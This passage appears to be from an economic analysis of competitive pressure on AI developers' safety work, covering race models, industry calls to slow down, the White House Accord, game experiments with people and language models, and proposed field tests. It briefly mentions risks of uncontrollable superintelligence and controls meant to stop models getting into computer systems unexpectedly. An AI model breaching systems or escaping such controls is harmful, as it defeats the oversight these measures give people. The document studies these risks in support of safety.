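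Anthropic's other steps are better evidence of concern for outsiders. Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Such filters mainly protect people who are not customers, and the company gives up sales while it waits. As an experiment, it also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in capability research. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post says Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety.

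Critics still find these steps too small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks they go in the right direction but wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible and governments to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. The group argues for a much longer delay because of the danger of superintelligent AI that nobody can control. Under moderate assumptions, the right length for the delay depends on how many ordinary accidents the extra security and testing would prevent, and Anthropic has not published an estimate of that.

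### Calls for everyone to slow down

Many people in the AI industry say they want it to slow down. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. In September Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of development together, and that the United States seek to cooperate with China on safety. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call.

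In a November essay, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, and limits on how fast AI could improve itself. It would also give the government power over the pace of the most advanced development. One proposal was a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition.

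These calls fit the race models well. A chief executive in such a race would keep racing and ask for a law against it, without being a hypocrite. The calls are therefore evidence that developers move faster than the joint-profit benchmark.

They are weaker evidence that the pace is too fast for society. Firms can also gain from a joint slowdown because it spares them the expense of taking each other's customers. Those customers, however, wait longer for better products. Car makers, for example, might all welcome a rule that limited them to redesigning their models half as often.

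The details of a proposal can help distinguish public interest from self-protection. A company that mainly wanted to protect itself would favour rules that were costly for newcomers and ask for protection from lawsuits in return. Under the law Amodei proposes, a company that complied would still be liable if it failed to take reasonable care, and states could pass stricter rules in most areas. But because companies would be liable only for negligence, careful ones could still launch some products that were not worth their full cost to society.

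Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a safety standards body of their own, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They hope to launch it by early 2027. Shared standards could help each company trust that the others will finish their tests. But the three would be writing rules for an industry they lead, and people who are harmed by AI but are not their customers would have no vote.

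## Laboratory experiments and ways to test the claims

Because researchers cannot rerun the AI industry with fewer competitors or different laws, some ask volunteers to play a simplified version of it many times. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them. In the game, each participant ran a company racing their partner's company to develop a new technology.

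### People racing for a prize

In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player's company forward 1 step, and an unsafe choice moved it 1.5. Unsafe choices also earned more in that round. Two safe players earned 1 unit each and two unsafe players earned 2 each, while an unsafe player facing a safe one earned 2.4 and the safe player earned 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average. The company in front at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split it.

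Only winners, including tied ones, faced a risk from their unsafe choices. A winner who had played unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all earnings from the race, depending on the group. A winner who had done so in half the rounds faced half that risk.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions. They predicted that people would play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's attitudes to risk would influence how often they played unsafe. Neither prediction held. Participants played unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their choices in a separate gambling task did not predict how often they played unsafe in the race.

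The researchers added the 10% group later, and it played unsafe 64% of the time. This looks like a response to lower risk, but the three groups also played at different times and differed in nationality. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group.

The size of the prize may explain why raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no difference. The table shows a participant's expected earnings in a nine-round race against a rival who always played safe.

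| Participant's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always unsafe | 109 | 49 | 12 |

One unsafe choice pays well in all three groups because it adds very little risk and puts the company half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize. In most markets, such a small lead would earn less. In Choi and colleagues' race model, for example, an early firm keeps perhaps 60% or 70% of the customers.

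After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants. People were more likely to play unsafe if their rival had just done so (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). This effect would raise a 50% chance of playing unsafe to 65%. The coefficient was only 0.282 (p = 0.057) in the type of analysis they had registered in advance, which accounts for some pairs playing unsafe more than others throughout. Part of the larger estimate may therefore come from the whole history of the race rather than the rival's last move.

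The evidence that people took more risks when they were behind is weaker, although the paper's title refers to this finding. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a participant was behind was associated with about 34% higher odds of playing unsafe (p = 0.048). The result was no longer statistically significant when the analysis left out participants' first-round choices (p = 0.113). Among people who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to play unsafe again. A researcher who checks ten unrelated patterns has a 40% chance of finding at least one with p below 0.05 by luck, so the finding about players who were behind needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

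Both patterns fit the theory that firms race for fear of missing out, but the experiment does not show that competition makes people less safe. Every participant had one rival and competed for the same prize. Without a group that developed the technology alone, we can't tell how much of the 56% was due to competition and how much to the higher pay for unsafe choices. The experiment also cannot show whether people take more risks when others bear the harm, because a setback destroyed only the winner's own earnings (L = D in the basic model).

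A new experiment could test how safety choices change when people race a rival and when a stranger bears the losses. Half of the participants would race a rival, and the other half would work alone towards a target that paid about as much on average. Within each half, some participants would lose their own earnings after a setback, while for others a stranger would lose the same amount instead. A computer could play the rival and choose its unsafe rounds at random, which would help show whether people copy a rival's unsafe choices.

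Based on the variation among participants in the existing data, an experiment would need about 90 people in each group to detect a difference of ten percentage points, or up to 180 where partners influence each other. Detecting a five-point difference would take four times as many. Even a clear result would be about people playing for a few pounds, without the lawyers, directors and reputations that influence a real company.

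### Language models as players

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The human average was 56%.

GPT-5.4-nano came close to that average but did not play the way people did. The rival's previous move was the best predictor of what people did next, but it barely helped predict GPT-5.4-nano's choices. Claude Opus 5's choices depended almost entirely on the level of risk. It nearly always played unsafe when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

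People's choices also differ from what a simple theory predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which players copy strategies that earn more. Pham and colleagues report that its main version predicts unsafe play 99% of the time at the lowest maximum risk, 98% at the middle one and 2% at the highest. People played unsafely 64%, 56% and 56% of the time. The model comes close to these figures only if success has very little effect on which strategies spread.

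An experimenter can make the models play carefully or recklessly by rewriting a sentence about the company's executive. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-loving of six types raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, a measured taste for gambling had almost no relation to how they played.

Adding competitors had no consistent effect. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so even a steady rise would have been hard to attribute to competition alone.

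A language model may also give sensible-looking answers without correctly tracking the state of the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. Its answers were correct 97% of the time when asked to recall the rules, but only 22% of the time when asked how a move would change the state of the race.

We can learn very little from these results about how AI companies behave, and Pham and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Such simulations are more useful for finding faults in an experiment before paying people to take part. They would also be direct evidence of a company's behavior if it let a model decide when to release its products.

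*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a simulation closer to a real market, in which language models run six invented AI companies and divide their effort between research, safety and product. The company descriptions are based on the public images of real companies and contain no instructions on how to behave. But one describes a company that is trying to show that putting safety first can be commercially viable. A model running that company may put more effort into safety because of the description, whether or not the market rewards it.

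### What each explanation predicts

A test is most useful when competing explanations predict different results. The table shows how each of five changes should affect a firm's safety work if a single explanation accounts for most of the firm's behaviour. Explanations in the same cell predict the same result, so that change alone cannot distinguish between them.

| Change | Safety should rise if the main influence is | Safety should fall if it is | Safety should change little if it is |
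|---|---|---|---|
| More liability | Unpaid harm to outsiders; buyers who cannot see safety; a race to release | A shortage of cash | Assets too small to pay damages |
| Better disclosure | Buyers who cannot see safety | Rewards for visible work that draw staff from hidden work | Unpaid harm to outsiders; assets too small to pay damages |
| A closer rival | Competition for customers who value safety | A race to release | Unpaid harm to outsiders |
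| More debt | None of these | Assets too small to pay damages; shareholders gambling with lenders' money; a shortage of cash | Buyers who cannot see safety |
| Customers bear more of the same total harm | Unpaid harm to outsiders; assets too small to pay damages; a race to release | None of these | Buyers who cannot see safety |

If safety improves after courts become stricter, firms may have been ignoring harm to outsiders, or liability may have made up for customers' ignorance about safety. Better disclosure would help separate these explanations, because customers who learn more about safety will reward it only if they bear some of the harm.

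Three explanations predict that debt makes firms less safe, but each implies a different remedy. If firms have too few assets to pay their victims, compulsory insurance should help. If they cannot afford to test, extra cash should help, and if shareholders are taking risks with lenders' money, stricter loan conditions should. A study that changed only the amount of debt could not show which remedy would work.

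A closer rival could also affect testing in two ways that cancel out. A firm might cut five days of testing to release sooner and add five days to make its agent more reliable, leaving the total unchanged. Researchers could detect this by recording the time spent on each kind of test separately. Competition for customers should increase the time spent testing for faults that customers notice, such as lost files, while a race should reduce the time spent testing for faults they do not notice.

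Confirming any one of these predictions would not by itself show that firms invest too little in safety. A firm may spend more on safety after its liability increases even if it was already spending more than was best for society.

### Testing time when a rival launches

The most direct field test of racing would be to check whether developers shorten their safety tests when a rival releases a competing model. Researchers would need to know when each developer finished training a model, began testing it and released it. Release dates are public, but the other dates would have to come from developers or their outside evaluators.

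Simply comparing tests during which a rival launched with tests during which none did would be misleading, because a long test is more likely to include a launch. If rivals launch about once every 60 days, a 10-day test has a 15% chance of including a launch and a 40-day test has a 49% chance. Launches would then seem to make tests longer even if they had no effect on test length.

Researchers could test whether AI developers race each other by recording each developer's planned release date before a rival's launch and measuring how far the actual date moved. If developers released a week early after a rival's surprise launch and on schedule otherwise, that would be good evidence of a race.

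The main threat is that rival launches and faster testing could have a common cause. A new training method might let several developers finish at once, and better automated tests might let all of them test faster. The best launches to study are therefore those whose timing did not depend on the state of the technology, such as a release delayed for a month by a fire at a data centre. Researchers could also compare products that compete with the new model to products that do not. For example, a rival's coding model should put more pressure on a developer's coding agent than on its image generator.

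Researchers should also count the serious faults that each test missed. If rushed models have no more of these faults than other models, the developer may have cut only unnecessary work.

### Rules that start on different dates

When a law starts in one place before another, researchers can compare how much safety changed in each. This worked for the Texas bonding rule because thousands of oil producers became subject to it at different times. It is harder with AI because developers usually sell the same model everywhere. If a California law made developers more careful, customers in Nevada would get the safer model too, and comparing the two states would show no effect.

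Businesses that use AI are easier to compare. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from blaming harm on an AI's autonomy. To study this law, researchers could ask companies in California and neighbouring states how often a person must approve an AI agent's payments, and compare how this changed in each state after the law began. They would need records from before then. The main threat to this comparison is that Californian companies may have adopted agents earlier and learned from their mistakes sooner.

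The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, cover some harms, such as injury, but not others, such as purely financial loss. Researchers could therefore compare how much a single developer does to prevent each kind. If liability matters, the developer should do more to prevent the harms it must pay for.

This comparison can exaggerate the effect if developers move staff from one kind of work to the other. Suppose a developer has 50 people working on harms the rules will cover and 50 on other harms. After the rules take effect, it has 60 and 45. The gap is 15 people, but the developer has added only five. Developers may also release products early to avoid the new rules, so products released just before the deadline may be unusually risky.

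Thousands of businesses use AI, but only a few companies develop the most capable models. Counting each company's products separately adds only limited information, because its managers make similar decisions about all of its products. If six developers each have 50 products, and safety changes to products from the same developer have a correlation of 0.3, the 300 products provide about as much information as 19 unrelated ones.

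### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for each company to have internal safety controls, a team to make sure they work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. Stan (2026), in *'This is a start'*, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the one-page text, and that it set no penalties or timeline.

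The companies agreed on deadlines in December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will implement the controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for the controls, and will aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the commitments are still voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Gan adds that the accord does not require companies to publish the auditors' findings.

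If a researcher compared accidents at the six companies before and after these dates and found a 30% drop in early 2027, the accord would be only one possible reason. The companies are also still responding to the Hugging Face attack, new models will have replaced the old ones, and developers may have learned to test more safely. Normally the researcher would check whether accidents fell as much at similar companies that had not signed, but almost every leading American developer signed, and they all have the same deadlines.

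Microsoft and Amazon could serve as comparisons because their leaders attended the White House lunch but neither company signed the accord. However, whatever led them not to sign may also affect their safety work. They also sell some of the signatories' models through their cloud services, so they may benefit from the same improvements. Among the signatories, hiring an auditor may change less at Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already invited outside evaluators, than at SpaceX.

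The government could have learned more by randomly choosing three of the six companies to hire auditors in December and having the other three hire them in June. Researchers could then have compared the two groups in the months between. The experiment would still have been small. There are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six, so even if audits did nothing, there would be a 5% chance that the three early companies were the three that improved most.

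Researchers can still learn from the accord by comparing accident rates. Its controls are meant, among other things, to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, so accidents of this kind should fall faster than accidents the controls do not address. To measure this, researchers need to record the current rates before the controls begin.

Auditors may also find accidents that companies used to miss. Suppose the controls cut the true number of accidents from 20 to 15, while the auditors raise the share that companies detect from 40% to 80%. The recorded number would rise from 8 to 12, and the accord would seem to have failed. Researchers could reduce this problem by counting only accidents that outsiders discovered.

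Researchers could also test Gan's prediction that companies under the accord will develop AI faster if safety work becomes more effective. The accord doesn't limit their pace, and they would have less reason to go slowly. In Gan's main example, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if developers kept the same pace, but they speed up, and the chance falls only to 66%. These figures assume stakes far above moderate ones, but faster development could also offset some of the safety gains for ordinary accidents. A study of the accord should therefore also record how quickly the companies release new models.

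### Share prices and insurance quotes

When a company discloses an accident, the fall in its share price shows how much investors expect the accident to cost it. Researchers would compare the price change that day with the change they would expect given the rest of the market. In principle, the difference measures the whole private loss L, including losses from departing customers and future regulation, which do not appear in court records.

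Most accidents at a very large company would affect its share price too little for researchers to detect. A $500 million loss is 0.1% of the value of a company worth $500 billion. If its shares typically move by 2% a day for unrelated reasons, researchers would need about 3,100 such accidents to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. They could measure the effect of a single accident only if the loss was enormous. Anthropic disclosed incidents in the summer of 2026, but its shares didn't begin trading until that November, so researchers can't use its share price to measure how investors reacted.

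Rivals' share prices would help to show whom customers blame. If an accident reduced one developer's value by $30 billion and raised its rivals' by $20 billion, that would suggest investors expected most of the lost business to move to competitors. If the rivals' shares fell too, that would suggest investors expected customers or regulators to blame the whole industry. The main problem with this test is that other news on the same day could also move share prices, especially if the developer announces the accident together with a new product or its quarterly profits.

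Insurance prices could measure smaller risks. Researchers could send insurers invented applications from a hospital, identical except for the safety record of the AI developer it used. If insurers quoted $1.0 million for one developer's customers and $1.4 million for another's, a buyer would have a clear reason to prefer the first developer. But an insurer may answer carelessly if it knows nobody will buy the policy. Many insurers also exclude AI altogether, so the quotes would come from those most willing to take the risk. And premiums reflect only the losses insurers pay for, so they cannot measure all of D.

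### What customers choose

Most studies of customers concern privacy, so researchers still need to learn what businesses will pay for a model that makes fewer costly mistakes. In the earlier example of agents that pay invoices, testing costs $150 a year and cuts the chance of a $10,000 mistake from 5% to 1%. This reduction is worth $400 to a buyer who cares only about money. An online marketplace could offer agents to businesses at randomly chosen prices and show independent test results to a random half of the businesses.

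If businesses that saw the test results paid $400 more for the careful agent, buyers' ignorance would be the main obstacle, and disclosing the results would remove it. If they paid only $100 more, a developer would not recover the cost of testing even with disclosure.

The same experiment could test how much customers care about outsiders. Researchers would offer some businesses an agent that prevents $400 of their own losses, and offer others an agent that prevents $400 of losses to strangers. If the second group paid only $20 extra, developers would get from customers about a twentieth of the incentive they need to protect outsiders.

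The purchases must involve real money. Even then, showing a safety score beside the price may make buyers think about safety more than they usually would. Researchers could check this by putting the score on a second page and counting how many customers open it.

### Safety budgets

Researchers could look for under-investment more directly if companies published audited figures for safety spending, but there is no agreed definition of safety spending yet. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on research, including $60 million on tests for dangerous behaviour, $40 million on filters against misuse, $90 million on protecting its models from theft and $150 million on training them to follow instructions. It could truthfully report that safety takes 6% of its research budget, counting only the tests, or 34%, counting all four.

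An auditor could publish each category separately so that readers could choose their own definition. Two people could also independently classify the same random sample of projects and report how often they disagreed. The audit should cover staff and computing power as well as money. It should also record delays separately, because a six-week wait may cost more than the whole testing budget without appearing in the accounts.

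Once the figures existed, researchers could compare each company's spending before and after a new law or a serious accident. The main threat to this comparison is that a company under pressure to spend more on safety could relabel its instruction-following work as safety without changing the work. Comparisons between companies are even harder, since a company with more dangerous products ought to spend more.

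Even a perfect audit would show only how much a company spent on safety, but whether it spent too little depends on what the next dollar would achieve. To measure that, a developer could choose 20 of its next 40 updates at random and test them for an extra week. Suppose each extra week costs $500,000, and the extra testing reveals five serious faults that the normal tests missed. Suppose also that each fault would have caused an expected $4 million of harm in total, including harm to people outside the company. The developer would have spent $10 million to prevent $20 million of harm, which means it had been testing too little, unless customers lost more than $10 million by waiting for the updates.

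This experiment would need only one willing developer, but willing developers may be more careful than the rest. A developer might also do less normal testing on updates it expected to test again. Outside evaluators could prevent this by choosing which updates to retest only after the normal tests had finished.

### Testing the theories

Economists can also test a theory without new data by changing its assumptions until the conclusion reverses. For example, Gan measures the pressure to race by how much a month of delay must reduce risk before a developer will accept it. How adding developers affects this pressure depends on whether a new developer adds to the total danger.

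| Number of developers | Total danger stays the same at a given pace | Each developer adds its own danger |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 8.0% |

In the first case, each developer is responsible for a smaller share of the danger as the number of developers grows, so it has less reason to slow down. In the second, its responsibility stays the same, and adding a fourth developer slightly reduces the pressure to race because the prize becomes a smaller part of what each has to gain. In Gan's examples, total risk still rises in both cases. Whether more competitors make each developer race harder therefore depends on where the danger comes from, which engineers may be better able to judge than economists.

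Researchers could test the formula for release timing, L = D/(1 + C), with real figures for a product. They could estimate C, customers' benefit beyond the price they pay as a multiple of the developer's profit, by offering the product at random prices. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month, of which $15 is profit. Of every 100 customers, 40 would still pay $40, and 10 of those would pay $80. At the $20 price, those 10 gain at least $60 each and the other 30 at least $20 each, for a total of at least $1,200. The developer's profit is $1,500, so C is at least 0.8, and by the formula the developer should bear at most 56% of the harm. If customers who refuse the higher price move to a rival, the experiment will understate how much they value AI.

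D is harder to estimate because a few large accidents may cause most of the harm. If 999 accidents in 1,000 cost $100,000 and the other costs $1 billion, the average is about $1.1 million. A researcher who collected 100 accidents would have a 90% chance of missing the large one and therefore putting the average at $100,000. Estimates of D therefore need records of past accidents as well as engineers' and insurers' judgments about accidents that haven't happened yet.

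Researchers could estimate L by adding up compensation, legal costs and lost business. Business that moves to a rival counts towards L but should not count towards D.

Rough estimates may be enough to tell whether a developer is too hasty or too cautious in releasing products. If C is between 0.5 and 3, the formula implies that a developer should bear between 25% and 67% of the harm. A developer estimated to bear between 10% and 20% is therefore too hasty for any value of C in that range. If the estimate is between 20% and 50%, the developer could be too hasty or too cautious, and researchers would need better figures to tell which.
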